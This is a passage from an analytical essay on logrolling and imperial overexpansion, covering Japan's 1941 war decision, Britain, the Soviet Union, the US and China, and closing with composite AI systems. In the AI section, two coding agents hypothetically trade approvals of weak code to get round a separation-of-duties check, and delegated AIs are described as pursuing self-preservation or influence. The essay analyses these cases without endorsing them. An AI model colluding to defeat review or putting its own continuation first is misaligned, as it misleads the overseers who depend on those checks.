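These gloomy conclusions became reasons to start the war soon, though they might have led to a decision against it. Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by more than 10 percent in two months. The army was losing its chance to fight in the south before spring, when it might have to fight the Soviet Union as well. The study favored waiting until March 1942 for diplomatic reasons, but it recommended attacking by early December for military ones.

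The conference considered three courses:

- continue the talks and endure the situation even if they failed
- break off the talks and attack at once
- continue the talks while preparing for war, and attack if diplomacy had not succeeded by the beginning of December

It chose the last of these, so the government could again put off choosing between diplomacy and war until one became impossible. The new navy minister and the head of the planning board had at first wanted to avoid war, but they changed their minds after an optimistic forecast of shipping losses. The foreign and finance ministers had opposed war, but eventually they consented too.

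On November 26 the United States presented its own terms, and the carriers that would attack Pearl Harbor left for Hawaii. An imperial conference formally decided on war five days later.

### Why the navy did not refuse

Japan could not fight a Pacific war without its navy, so the navy could veto one. Tirpitz had used his veto to protect the German fleet from diplomacy, whereas Japan's navy could have used its veto to stop a war that many of its officers feared. On November 30, 1941, Prince Takamatsu, a naval officer and the emperor's brother, told the emperor that the navy was in no position to fight and hoped to avoid war. The same day, the navy minister and the chief of the Naval General Staff told the emperor that the navy's preparations for war were complete.

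A common explanation is that the navy's budget depended on the American threat. Since 1936 the government had set naval strength by the size of the US fleet. If the admirals admitted that no affordable fleet could win a long war with America, the army could ask why the navy needed so much steel and oil. The navy's behavior in 1940 and 1941 fits this explanation well. It accepted the German alliance while asking for war preparations, tried to stop the army from diverting resources north, and made naval preparations a condition of Oikawa's staying in the cabinet.

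This evidence shows that the navy had an interest in the threat of war, but not that this interest kept Oikawa from speaking on October 12. One might expect a minister who was mainly protecting his budget to talk up the navy's chances. Oikawa said as little about them as he could, which looks more like an attempt to avoid blame. The Japan Times commentary *cost of passive power struggles* (2014) argues that the prime minister's office, the navy, the army and the imperial household all tried to evade responsibility for matters that did not benefit them. At the October 12 meeting, Oikawa deferred to Konoe, Konoe said he could not take responsibility for a war, and Tojo cited the high command and the September decision.

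The two motives can work together, because a navy that has justified its budget for years by preparing to fight America would be especially embarrassed to say that it can't.

Some officers also thought Japan had a chance if it fought soon. Nagano Osami, the chief of the Naval General Staff, would not predict how a war would look in its third year, but he repeatedly argued that it was better to fight now than later. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the navy, Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the navy's main fleet, concluded in late 1940 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was Japan's best chance in a war against great odds. He explained his ideas in a memorandum to Oikawa in January 1941.

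The word "silence" also exaggerates what the navy concealed. The October study openly stated that Japan had no way to force an American surrender and that the outcome of a long war would depend largely on national resources. Everyone at the conference knew that the United States had more of them. The navy held back only the conclusion that Japan should not fight. Tojo's complaint on October 14 suggests that a plain refusal from the navy could have made a difference, at least while Konoe was still prime minister.

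### One sentence, three offensives

The army's deployments at the start of the Pacific war are some of the clearest evidence that the services had never agreed on priorities. In December 1941 the army had fifty numbered divisions and a cavalry group about as large as a division. According to Shindo, it assigned ten divisions to the southern operation and kept 22 in China, 13 in Manchuria and six in Japan, Taiwan and Korea. So Japan attacked the United States, Britain and the Netherlands with about a fifth of its divisions, while more than two thirds stayed in China and Manchuria.

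The first operations went smoothly because both services wanted to seize the region's resources and destroy the American and British bases there. They had also agreed in November 1941 that Japan would then defend a perimeter until the Americans lost the will to fight, but they had not agreed where to draw it.

When the southern operation ended in early 1942, the army wanted to bring six divisions back from Southeast Asia to concentrate on China and prepare for war with the Soviet Union. The Naval General Staff wanted to invade Australia. The army refused because an invasion would have required ten to twelve more divisions. It did agree to an advance toward Fiji and Samoa, because the navy asked for only nine or ten battalions, roughly the infantry of one division.

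Yamamoto thought that neither a defensive perimeter nor an attack near Australia would end the war soon enough, and he wanted to push east to Midway. On March 7 the services settled the argument with a set of guidelines. Japan would keep expanding its successes and establish an undefeatable long-term position, while taking "positive measures" when it had the opportunity. Each staff read this sentence as approval of its own plan:

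| Staff | Its reading of the guidelines | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Army General Staff | Go on the defensive in the south and return to China and the Soviet threat | The army canceled plans for a major offensive in China |
| Naval General Staff | Keep attacking in the South Pacific | The Allies stopped the advance in the Coral Sea in May 1942, then defeated Japan in New Guinea and the Solomon Islands |
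| Combined Fleet, under Yamamoto | Attack Midway | The fleet lost badly in June 1942 |

Japan canceled its advance toward Fiji and Samoa after heavy naval losses at Midway. It had divided its forces while facing enemies with far greater resources.

A year later the services had to decide where to make a stand in the Solomons. The army wanted to pull back to Bougainville, because it had already lost men it could not supply on Guadalcanal. The navy wanted to hold New Georgia, farther forward, to keep the fighting away from its base at Rabaul. On March 22, 1943, they agreed to hold both lines. The navy would defend New Georgia with its own landing troops, and the army would defend Bougainville. When the Americans attacked New Georgia that summer, Japan could not supply or reinforce it adequately. The services did not approve a common line for the whole Pacific until September.

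In both of these wartime agreements, the staffs settled on wording that let each of them carry on, mostly with its own forces, instead of trading support. The harm came from dividing ships, troops and supplies that Japan needed in one place, and this resembles a commons problem more than a logroll. Such an agreement is also easier to reach than a real trade, because neither side has to keep a promise later.

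### Other explanations

Insubordinate officers started much of Japan's expansion without needing a bargain between the services. Smethurst (2020), in *Planning for War*, describes how army officers murdered Manchuria's warlord in 1928, staged the explosion that led to the region's conquest in 1931, and provoked the clash near Beijing that began the war with China in 1937. Their superiors usually accepted the results because they wanted control of Manchuria too. One colonel was promptly promoted after he had several newspaper editors assassinated in 1935 and blamed Chinese extremists.

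Smethurst finds that plots from below almost disappeared after the summer of 1937, and that Japan's top leaders made the decisions of 1940 and 1941. There were exceptions. In 1940, for example, some officers attacked French troops in northern Indochina despite an agreement with France. Still, insubordination explains how Japan got into Manchuria and China much better than it explains the attack on Pearl Harbor.

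The war in China is a stronger rival explanation. Barnhart told ChinaTalk that the war used up resources Japan already had and antagonized the United States, even though Japan was supposedly expanding to become self-sufficient. It also gave the army a reason to go south in 1940 and made a settlement with Washington very difficult in 1941. The army's refusal to withdraw from China was a veto by one service and would have been an obstacle even if the navy had never traded anything.

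Haggard and Kang (2025) trace Japan's turn against the international order to the period after the First World War, when military planners concluded that a modern war required self-sufficiency in resources and production. This idea began to guide policy when the liberal order of the 1920s broke down. Barnhart gives a similar account of the army, which believed that Germany had lost because its economy depended on imports. Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States. This shared belief could have led both services to expand south without a deal between them, but it does less to explain why they also kept so many troops facing north.

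The oil embargo explains why Japan went to war in late 1941. In a study of the decision, Jeffrey Record argues that by that autumn Japan's leaders saw economic suffocation and giving up the empire on the Asian mainland as the only alternatives to war. He blames miscalculations on both sides, though he considers Japanese aggression the root cause. But the embargo was a response to the move into southern Indochina, which the army and navy had both supported. It was part of the foreign resistance that their agreements had provoked, so it can't replace those agreements as an explanation.

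Smethurst argues that the army's staff officers knew Japan could not win and went to war anyway. They had trained to compare economies and armies, and in 1937 the American economy was almost five times the size of Japan's. He suggests several motives, including ambition, resentment of Western arrogance and faith in the superior spirit of Japanese soldiers. The last motive doesn't fit his argument well, because an officer who trusted in spirit might have expected to win. His evidence that officers had the figures is stronger than his evidence about what they concluded from them. Some may have expected to lose but preferred a small chance of victory to a slow decline as the oil ran out.

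Bargaining between the army and navy best explains the breadth of Japan's commitments. In 1936, 1940 and July 1941, it let both add new enemies without giving up plans against the old ones, and it protected the naval preparations that later made war seem feasible. It does much less to explain why the war in China began or why the army refused to leave.

By 1945 both services had lost everything they had built since 1936, and Japan had also lost its colonies. This was, in the strong sense, an outcome that no one chose, when compared with carrying out none of their projects. In November 1941, however, the leaders were comparing war with life under an embargo that their own earlier decisions had helped bring about, rather than with the peace of 1936. Togo Shigenori, the foreign minister, thought the others were too pessimistic even about life without war. He argued that things would improve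 if the Americans eased their terms slightly and Japan accepted them. Almost everyone else believed that Japan would become a third-rate country without its possessions on the mainland, though it later lost them all and grew rich.

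## Whether a central authority or a broad electorate prevents it

In Japan, nobody had both the power to decide whether the army's enemy or the navy's took priority and a reason to consider the cost of preparing to fight both. Snyder's theory predicts less overexpansion in states where somebody has that power and that reason, whether a ruler, a small ruling committee or voters who can dismiss a government that started a costly war.

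### How much of the loss a decision-maker bears

The idea of an encompassing interest comes from work on why rulers do anything useful for their subjects. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best government because a king owns the country and repairs it, as a homeowner repairs faulty wiring. Olson partly agreed. An actor's interest in a country becomes more encompassing as its share of the country's gains and losses grows. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income benefits from spending another coin on roads and police as long as it raises that income by more than three coins. He spends less than would be best for the country, but more than a passing bandit, who would spend nothing.

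The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose a war would lower a country's income by 90. A lobby whose members receive 5 percent of national income would lose 4.5, and a ruler who takes a third would lose 30. Olson argues that a democratic majority has a larger stake than the ruler because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling the taxes. If they take a third in taxes and earn 60 percent of the rest, their share is about 73 percent, and the war would cost them 66. If the war also brought whoever decided on it a private benefit of 40, the lobby and the ruler would want it, but the majority wouldn't. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing from the minority for itself.

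An encompassing interest is a limited restraint, though. Olson points out that a ruler who expects a short reign has reason to seize whatever he can immediately, and for the same reason he can ignore damage from a war if it will come after he has gone. The interest also covers only the ruler's own territory. Losses to foreigners matter to him only if they can impose losses on him in return, so an encompassing interest discourages unprofitable expansion rather than aggression in general.

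### Victorian Britain

Snyder's theory should explain Britain easily. Britain industrialized early, and according to Wikisum, Snyder expects democracies to spread power among interest groups instead of concentrating it. His theory therefore predicts that Britain would expand where doing so took few resources and stop where it took too many.

Britain had enough groups to logroll. *Victorian Origins*, a history of how the nineteenth-century empire took shape, describes imperialists from different classes and interests, with contradictory motives, rival ideas of what the empire was for, and no common plan. But they drew on the same limited stock of ships, soldiers and capital, so they often had to compete, whereas the German factions could each get their own project.

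The settlements with France and Russia after 1900 fit the prediction well, since Britain had too many enemies and reduced the number. It is less clear whether voters deserve the credit. They had re-elected the government in 1900, during the Boer War, and ministers and diplomats were the ones who worked out that the empire needed fewer rivals. Open debate may have helped them see this, but that is a different check from the threat of being voted out.

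Earlier in the century, political accountability sometimes favored war. Rathbone, in *Lord Palmerston*, describes how a British government fell in January 1855 over its leadership of the Crimean War against Russia. The prime minister, Lord Aberdeen, had seemed indecisive for months before the war began, and the more forceful Palmerston replaced him. Parliament had punished the government for fighting badly and perhaps for hesitating, but hardly for going to war. When the House of Commons censured Palmerston over a war in China two years later, he called an election and won.

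Only about a fifth of British men could vote at the time, so this was a weak test of a broad electorate. It still suggests that voters restrain a government only when they dislike what it is doing. A small, distant war against a weak opponent may burden each voter too little for them to dislike it.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet case is supposed to test the other check, a central authority. The Communist Party stood above the army and the ministries, and the members of its top committee, the Politburo, stood to lose everything if the country collapsed. However, many of them also ran or represented some part of the state. Such a committee might act in the interest of the whole country, or its members might protect one another's budgets. The theory allows for both, so we can make a firm prediction from it only if we know beforehand which kind of committee it is.

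The Soviet Union alternated between collective and single leadership, so the two can be compared within one country. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship* observes that collective rule followed Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev, lasting five to seven years each time. Neither form ever became an established institution, and both deteriorated.

The worst Soviet confrontations mostly came when one leader was dominant, not during the collective periods, which suggests that bargaining inside the committee was not the main source of Soviet aggression. Stalin was in sole control when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and Khrushchev had already defeated his main rivals when he threatened the city again and sent missiles to Cuba. The clearest exception is the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. A handful of Politburo members decided on it while Leonid Brezhnev was in poor health, and the war lasted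 nine years.

The retreats are better evidence for Snyder. Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Both seem to have recognized that their policy was losing them more than it could gain, as one would expect of rulers with an encompassing interest. Stalin was slow to recognize it. Snyder quotes Winston Churchill wondering in March 1949 why the Soviets had spent three years uniting the free world against them. The Western allies signed the treaty that created NATO a few days later, and the blockade ended in May.

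### The United States in the Cold War

Snyder finds some logrolling even in the United States. Of the states he studies, it should have been the hardest to push into overexpansion, because its voters paid the taxes, supplied the conscripts and could change the government every four years. He traces the American consensus of the early Cold War partly to a bargain between politicians who put Europe first and others who cared more about Asia. Promising to resist communism everywhere satisfied both groups, but it committed the country to defending both regions.

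Of these episodes, Vietnam fits worst. American combat troops fought there for eight years, and about 58,000 Americans died. Officials had argued that if Vietnam fell, nobody would believe American promises to defend Taiwan, Japan or Berlin. Snyder thinks the defeat damaged American credibility, if at all, mainly because officials had kept saying it would.

Voters turned against the Vietnam War only after its losses had become obvious. The case therefore contradicts the theory that voters prevent overexpansion, but it fits fairly well with the theory that they eventually end it. The United States left Vietnam, settled into a more patient strategy and outlasted the Soviet Union, whereas Germany and Japan responded to their difficulties by attacking more countries.

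Iraq raises a similar problem. Snyder wrote *Imperial Temptations* shortly before the American invasion of March 2003, and he cited recent signs that democracy was restraining the Bush administration. A wary public had helped push it to seek support at the United Nations, and it had not attacked North Korea when that country restarted its nuclear program. But Snyder attributes the restraint toward North Korea to fear of retaliation, which would restrain a dictator just as well. The invasion of Iraq went ahead, and voters reelected George W. Bush the following year.

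Officials also defended that war with most of the myths on Snyder's list, even though their country industrialized early and had no cartelized system. The explanations he suggests are sensible but don't involve logrolling: habits of speech left over from the Cold War, fear after September 11 and the temptations of overwhelming power.

### China under Hu Jintao

Susan Shirk's *Overreach* (2022), the most detailed attempt to apply Snyder's theory to a present-day state, describes logrolling in Hu Jintao's China. Hu, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, shared power with the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Shirk said in a talk hosted by the UCLA Burkle Center that the members let each colleague do as he liked in his own area instead of checking one another.

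According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Hu's predecessor Jiang Zemin enlarged the committee from seven members to nine in 2002, and the two new seats went to the officials in charge of the police and propaganda. Shirk calls these two departments, the military and the paramilitary police the "control coalition." All four gained when China seemed to be in danger.

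China's fisheries administration, its marine surveillance agency and the island province of Hainan began enforcing China's claims in the South China Sea from 2006. They took television crews along, and the publicity attracted nationalist support. The agencies received more ships and planes, but the neighboring countries became alarmed, which left China less secure. Popular nationalism is a poor explanation for how this started, because Chinese nationalists at the time cared about Japan and Taiwan and paid little attention to the South China Sea. Hu Jintao was relatively conciliatory toward both.

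It is less obvious that anybody was trading. Shirk says that this kind of logrolling is quite different from the congressional kind. It is a logroll if leaders who could have stopped each other's projects held back in exchange for the same restraint, but a commons problem if the agencies simply acted without asking. Some of the evidence points to a commons problem. The Strategist's review of the book recalls that when the army shot down a Chinese satellite in a 2007 test, the Foreign Ministry told the Americans it knew nothing about it. The review also says that the navy, the coastguard and fishing groups led by provincial governments stirred up disputes independently. People can't trade support for a project they haven't heard of, but the leaders above them may still have agreed afterward not to punish anyone. Shirk's account of the Standing Committee supports this part of the logrolling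 explanation best.

Another strength of her account is that it also covers domestic policy. She told the China Leadership Monitor that censorship, neighborhood surveillance and state direction of the economy all intensified between 2006 and 2008, when foreign policy was also changing. A theory about agencies competing for budgets would predict tighter control of Chinese websites, which a theory about China's growing power relative to the West would not obviously predict.

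Shirk thinks collective leadership could have ended differently. It had worked well under Deng Xiaoping and Jiang, who were strong enough to set priorities among their colleagues. Hu might also have built a rival coalition from private business, the coastal provinces and the urban middle class, but he never mobilized one, as she told The China Project in *‘Overreach’*. On this reading, the trouble came from the committee's weak chairman and lopsided membership, and sharing power alone would not have caused it.

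### China under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping took over in 2012 and removed most of the conditions for logrolling. His campaign against corruption has targeted about 1.5 million officials. Zhou Yongkang, who had led the control coalition, went to prison for life. Chinese assertiveness continued anyway, and Shirk thinks it got worse, so trades among leaders were probably not its only cause.

She blames frightened officials, who overdo Xi's policies and hide the damage. Her examples include three years of zero-COVID restrictions and abusive "wolf warrior" diplomacy. She also describes a mistake that was Xi's own. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he signed a declaration of unlimited friendship with Vladimir Putin. The United States had shared intelligence about the coming invasion, but Xi had not believed it.

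Snyder's theory can partly explain this. Under it, a unitary ruler will be careful if he judges the costs correctly, and Xi apparently lacks the information to do so. But officials conceal bad news from him because he can ruin them, so the concentrated authority that gives him an encompassing interest also makes it harder for him to act on it.

A skeptic could also say that China has been assertive under two very different political systems because it kept getting stronger under both, and that one cause is simpler than two. Shirk's best reply is still that the assertiveness began before the 2008 financial crisis, but China had already been growing quickly for decades by then. The early start is therefore better evidence against the crisis as the trigger than against rising power as a background cause. Perhaps power made assertiveness possible and domestic politics affected how clumsy it was,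 though the Chinese case alone can't settle this.

Shirk did see some room for correction, noting hints in early 2023 that Xi and his colleagues had recognized the harm and were adjusting their policies. A single ruler who does learn of a mistake can reverse it quickly, as Xi did when he dropped zero-COVID, whereas a coalition would first have to renegotiate its bargains.

### Comparing many governments

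Case studies of five or six countries can't show how often central authority restrains a state, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks divided dictatorships by whether other members of the regime can punish the leader, and by whether civilians or soldiers are in charge:

| Type | Who rules | Who can remove the leader | Example |
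|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilians | Senior party members | North Vietnam |
| Junta | Officers | Fellow officers | Argentina during the Falklands War |
| Boss | One civilian | Nobody, in practice | Saddam Hussein, Stalin |
| Strongman | One officer | Nobody, in practice | Idi Amin |

Weeks estimated how likely each type of government was to start a military confrontation with another country, using data on pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but juntas, bosses and strongmen started more conflicts. She argues that the civilian insiders in machines are skeptical of force and can punish a leader who uses it badly. Officers in juntas can also punish a leader, but they are readier to see force as a solution. Bosses and strongmen face nobody who can reliably stop them, and the qualities that help a man seize sole power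 may also make him more willing to fight.

The result supports half of Snyder's argument about central authority. A ruling committee seems to restrain a state, at least when civilians run it, but a single ruler with an equally large stake in the country does not. The result also gives little support to the idea that voters are a uniquely good check, since states run by civilian committees were about as restrained without them.

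Later research has made the finding about soldiers less certain. Military governments tend to arise in countries whose territory is under threat, and the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear once analysts account for these threats. The finding about personal rule has held up better. For example, among countries that can build nuclear weapons, those under personalist dictators are more likely than the others to start conflicts.

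None of this work measures logrolling. Hu's China would count as a machine, so the category includes committees that trade favors as well as committees that deliberate. Starting a confrontation is also different from overexpanding. A brief clash at sea can count as a conflict, and a state may start many and profit from each. *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks's later book-length version of the argument, also considers the outcomes of wars. Some kinds of regime are more likely to win the wars they start, and some leaders survive all but the worst defeats. These outcomes are closer to Snyder's question, because a leader who can survive a lost war has less reason to avoid one.

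### When one person decides

A ruler who controls everything doesn't need to build battleships to win the navy's support. He can rank the projects and cancel those whose losses exceed their benefits. In the earlier example of three factions, each project was worth 10, and *k* projects imposed a loss of *a* × *k*² on each faction. If *a* is 1, a ruler who bore all three factions' losses would carry out two projects and stop, because the third would add 10 in benefits and 15 in losses.

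That conclusion assumes that he wants only what the projects bring in. If he also values each conquest for its own sake at more than 5, he will carry out all three. He will also carry out all three if he places no value on conquest itself but believes that resistance is less than two thirds of its actual level. Olson thought that valuing conquest for its own sake was common. He wrote that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains, and that the Soviet dictators used a large part of their country's output to satisfy their tastes.

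Hitler had both problems. He wanted land in eastern Europe and had said so in print years before he took power. In 1938 Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, warned that attacking Czechoslovakia would lead to a war Germany would lose. He found too little support among the other generals and resigned. In Wilhelm's Germany the army had pressed for its own offensive plan, whereas here a central authority overruled a general who urged caution. Unified control also did not keep Germany from fighting several enemies at once. In 1941 Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while he was still fighting Britain, and in December he declared war on the United States.

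Snyder can connect Hitler to the older coalitions through blowback. He writes that in the 1920s the directors of Krupp controlled the wire services that supplied nationalist news to Germany's smaller towns, and that these towns later voted most heavily for Hitler. The readers may have been nationalists before they saw this news. Either way, a broad electorate helped bring Hitler to power, and factional bargaining cannot explain how he used that power.

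A ruler's colleagues can limit the damage if they can remove him. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two years after his retreat from Cuba, and he lived out his life on a pension. When a group of German officers tried to remove Hitler in July 1944, they had no means left except a bomb, which failed to kill him.

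## AI systems built from parts with separate objectives

An AI system can have many parts without containing anything like a faction. The groups in Snyder's coalitions had different aims, each controlled something the others needed, and nobody with an encompassing interest made the final decision. A composite agent can lack any of these features, and the ones that companies run today usually lack at least one.

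### Learning agents with separate rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action it could take in a given situation, and this estimate is called the action's Q-value. Later rewards count for less in this total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

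A program with several goals has many situations to learn about. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rabbit on a 25-square grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, food and wolf can be arranged in 15,625 ways. If one part of the program tracks only the rabbit and the food, and another tracks only the rabbit and the wolf, each part has 625 arrangements to learn.

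*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes a simple way to combine parts with separate objectives. Each part has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. It sends its Q-value for each available action to a central arbitrator, which adds the parts' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a program controls a rabbit, with one part for finding food and another for avoiding wolves. Moving north has a Q-value of 0.8 for the food part and −0.9 for the wolf part, and moving east has 0.5 for the food part and 0.2 for the wolf part. The totals are −0.1 for north and 0.7 for east, so the rabbit goes east. If each part sent only its favorite move, the arbitrator could not tell that east was also fairly good for finding food.

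But a Q-value depends on what the program does later, which no single part controls. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program can go to one of two goals, each worth 1 to a different part, or wait for a step. Reaching either goal ends the task. Each part calculates the value of waiting as if it will make the next choice and go straight to its own goal, so each gets 0.9. The arbitrator adds the parts' values and gets 1.8 for waiting but only 1 for either goal, so it waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and the program never reaches either goal.

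| Action | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if each part expects to choose next | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if the program will actually go to goal 1 next | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The parts can correct this by learning from the choices the arbitrator actually makes. Suppose each part replaces its old estimate for waiting with 0.9 times its estimate for whatever the program does next. While the program keeps waiting, each part's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.729, and so on. After six updates the total for waiting is about 0.96, which is less than 1, so the program goes to one of the goals. If that is goal 1, the estimates for waiting settle at 0.9 and 0, as in the last row of the table.

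These two ways of learning correspond to the standard methods Q-learning and Sarsa. In Q-learning, a part updates its estimates as if the next action will be the best one for itself, while in Sarsa it uses the action the program actually takes. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole program reaches its best policy if the parts use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues add that success isn't guaranteed when each part sees only some of the situation. If every part sees all of it, the parts' Sarsa updates add up exactly to those of one learner that receives the total reward, so the program behaves like a single agent.

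The error doesn't always ruin a program. An earlier program with overestimating parts learned faster and played better than several standard ones in a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects fruit in a maze. Laroche and colleagues found that the program became very unstable when they added random noise. Their corrected version scored about as well and remained stable with the noise.

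The same error can also make a program do too much. Suppose it can buy a battery for 1.5, with the cost split equally between two parts. Only one part will be able to use the battery, for a benefit of 1 in the next step, discounted to 0.9. Each part's estimate assumes that it will get the battery, so each reports a net gain of 0.9 minus 0.75, or 0.15, and the arbitrator buys it. The real total is 0.9 minus 1.5, a loss of 0.6.

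Neither mistake involves a trade. A part in this design can't withhold its report, trade it for something, or block the action the arbitrator picks. The arbitrator acts more like a ruler with an encompassing interest, because it counts every part's gains and losses.

If its estimates are accurate, such an arbitrator also can't choose an outcome that leaves every part worse off than doing nothing, because that outcome would have a lower total. This rules out an outcome chosen by no one in the strong sense. For example, the arbitrator would reject all six bills that left Adams, Baker and Clark at −1 each, because each bill took more from the other two members than it gave its sponsor. It would pass all six in the version where bystanders lost less, which left each member at +1 with a package that was nobody's first choice.

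Maximizing the sum can still benefit some parts at the expense of another, and the result depends on the units programmers choose for the rewards. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, the rabbit's overall performance got worse. Even then, an accurate arbitrator would not choose something that harmed every part, because multiplying a part's losses by ten does not turn them into gains. Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof that with three or more actions, no method of combining the parts' preferences can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once. Two of the conditions are that changing a part's units doesn't change the result and that no part always gets its way.

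They solved this by giving the arbitrator its own reward for the rabbit's overall success. The arbitrator then learned to let the wolf part decide when the wolf was near and the food part decide when the wolf was far away. They compare this arbitrator to a benevolent dictator, which also suggests the design's weakness, that none of the parts can overrule the arbitrator if programmers give it the wrong reward.

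More recent work mostly still adds up values but no longer gives the parts separate goals. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, study when the value of a large system's state is roughly the sum of values for its individual agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) divides a single team reward into what each agent adds to the contributions of the agents before it. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) splits the Q-value estimate by the components of an action. In *A Visual Reinforcement Learning-Based Separate Primitive Policy for Peg-in-Hole Tasks* (2025), a robot's Q-value is the sum of one part for locating a hole and another for inserting a peg. These two aims hardly compete, because the robot needs both to finish the job.

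Chang (2020) comes closer to a system with factions by treating one decision-maker as a society of self-interested parts. He compares it to a corporation, which seems to maximize profit like a single agent but consists of people solving their own problems, most of whom don't know that many of their colleagues exist. The comparison also suggests a limit on trading favors, since people can't trade with colleagues they don't know about.

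### Teams of language models

Large language models are programs that generate text. An agent built on one uses the model to plan a step, acts through software tools, checks the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) takes the main question about a team of such agents to be who governs them. It draws on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and finds that by mid-2026 companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose.

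Coding systems built from several agents leave little room for bargaining. An orchestrator agent can divide a task among worker agents that run in parallel, so one might write a login page while another writes tests for it. The workers have different assignments but serve the same request, and the orchestrator can reject what they produce. Customer-service systems leave even less room. A router agent typically passes a question to a specialist agent along with everything the customer wrote, and often only one agent is active at a time.

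In other teams, the agents have different principals, meaning the people or organizations they act for. Reid and colleagues note that even inside one company, agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. If the furniture company's sales, warehouse and accounts departments each had an agent, the three agents would have different objectives, and each would control something the others needed. The customer would still be dealing with one company, so the agents together would form a composite agent.

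Assigned roles can create separate objectives too. Suppose a company judges two coding agents by how many of their changes go into the product, but requires each to get the other's approval first. Each agent could then approve the other's weak code in return for approval of its own. The company's rule separates duties, so that nobody can both propose and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues mention this as a practice that companies can borrow from managing people. It is usually a sensible safeguard, but here it also gives each agent an approval to trade.

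Agents from different companies may have no common superior. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: one organization governs every agent, several organizations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet without any central authority. In the first arrangement, the organization can in principle stop a bad bargain. But agents can act faster than people can check their work, so the power to overrule them may be of little use.

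*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how assistants for different users might exchange concessions. For example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The one that gives way receives virtual currency from the other and can later spend it on concessions for a request that matters more to its user. This exchange is closer to selling a vote than to logrolling. The assistants also would not form a composite agent, since the hotel would be dealing with two separate customers.

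A currency could make logrolling less necessary by letting software agents pay one another to give up projects, which armies and navies had no obvious way to do.

### Goal conflict inside a system

An AI system can also acquire separate objectives as it delegates work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an AI that divides its goal among other AIs, as a chief executive delegates to department heads. The parts may not add up to the original goal, and the AIs that receive them may have other aims, such as preserving themselves or gaining influence. Hendrycks concludes that giving an AI the right goal does not guarantee that the whole system will pursue it.

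His examples come mostly from government, business and biology. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat, which meant eating less cheese. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but they can multiply and cause illness when antibiotics kill their competitors. These cases make it plausible that delegation inside an AI system could produce conflict, but they don't show how often it does. The two agencies also worked against each other, which is almost the opposite of logrolling, where factions support each other's projects.

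Hendrycks separates such conflicts from cases in which agents' choices produce an outcome none of them wants, such as overfishing or a recession. He points out that this can happen even when everyone has the same goal. For example, people may all want a lively seminar but come only if they expect others to come, so attendance falls until the seminar ends. Giving every agent in a team the same objective therefore removes their reason to trade favors but doesn't ensure that the team achieves that objective.

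In the same paper, Hendrycks also discusses the moral parliament, a design that would make trading part of how an AI decides. The AI simulates delegates for different ethical theories and follows the result of their vote. If people think utilitarianism has a 40 percent chance of being right, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics have 30 percent each, the theories get delegates in those proportions. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with happier digital beings. The Kantians would firmly oppose this but wouldn't care much about increasing human well-being. The two groups could agree that the AI will leave humans alone and make them as well off as possible.

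This deal protects people from what the utilitarians would have done alone, so it is a good example of a trade that helps outsiders. It isn't quite a logroll, because the Kantians are indifferent to what they support rather than opposed to it. Together the two groups have 70 percent of the delegates, so they could also make a deal at the expense of the virtue ethicists, or of anybody without a delegate.

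### Subagents inside one network

Training can produce something like several speakers inside one model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering often write out exchanges between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. This conversational behavior increased when researchers rewarded base models only for accuracy. Models also improved faster later on if they were first trained on conversations rather than monologues. A follow-up, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), adds that nobody had trained the models to hold these internal debates.

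These perspectives may support different answers, but they all contribute to one transcript, and training rewards only the final answer. A perspective gets no separate reward when its answer prevails, so the perspectives resemble colleagues solving a puzzle more than an army and a navy competing for steel.

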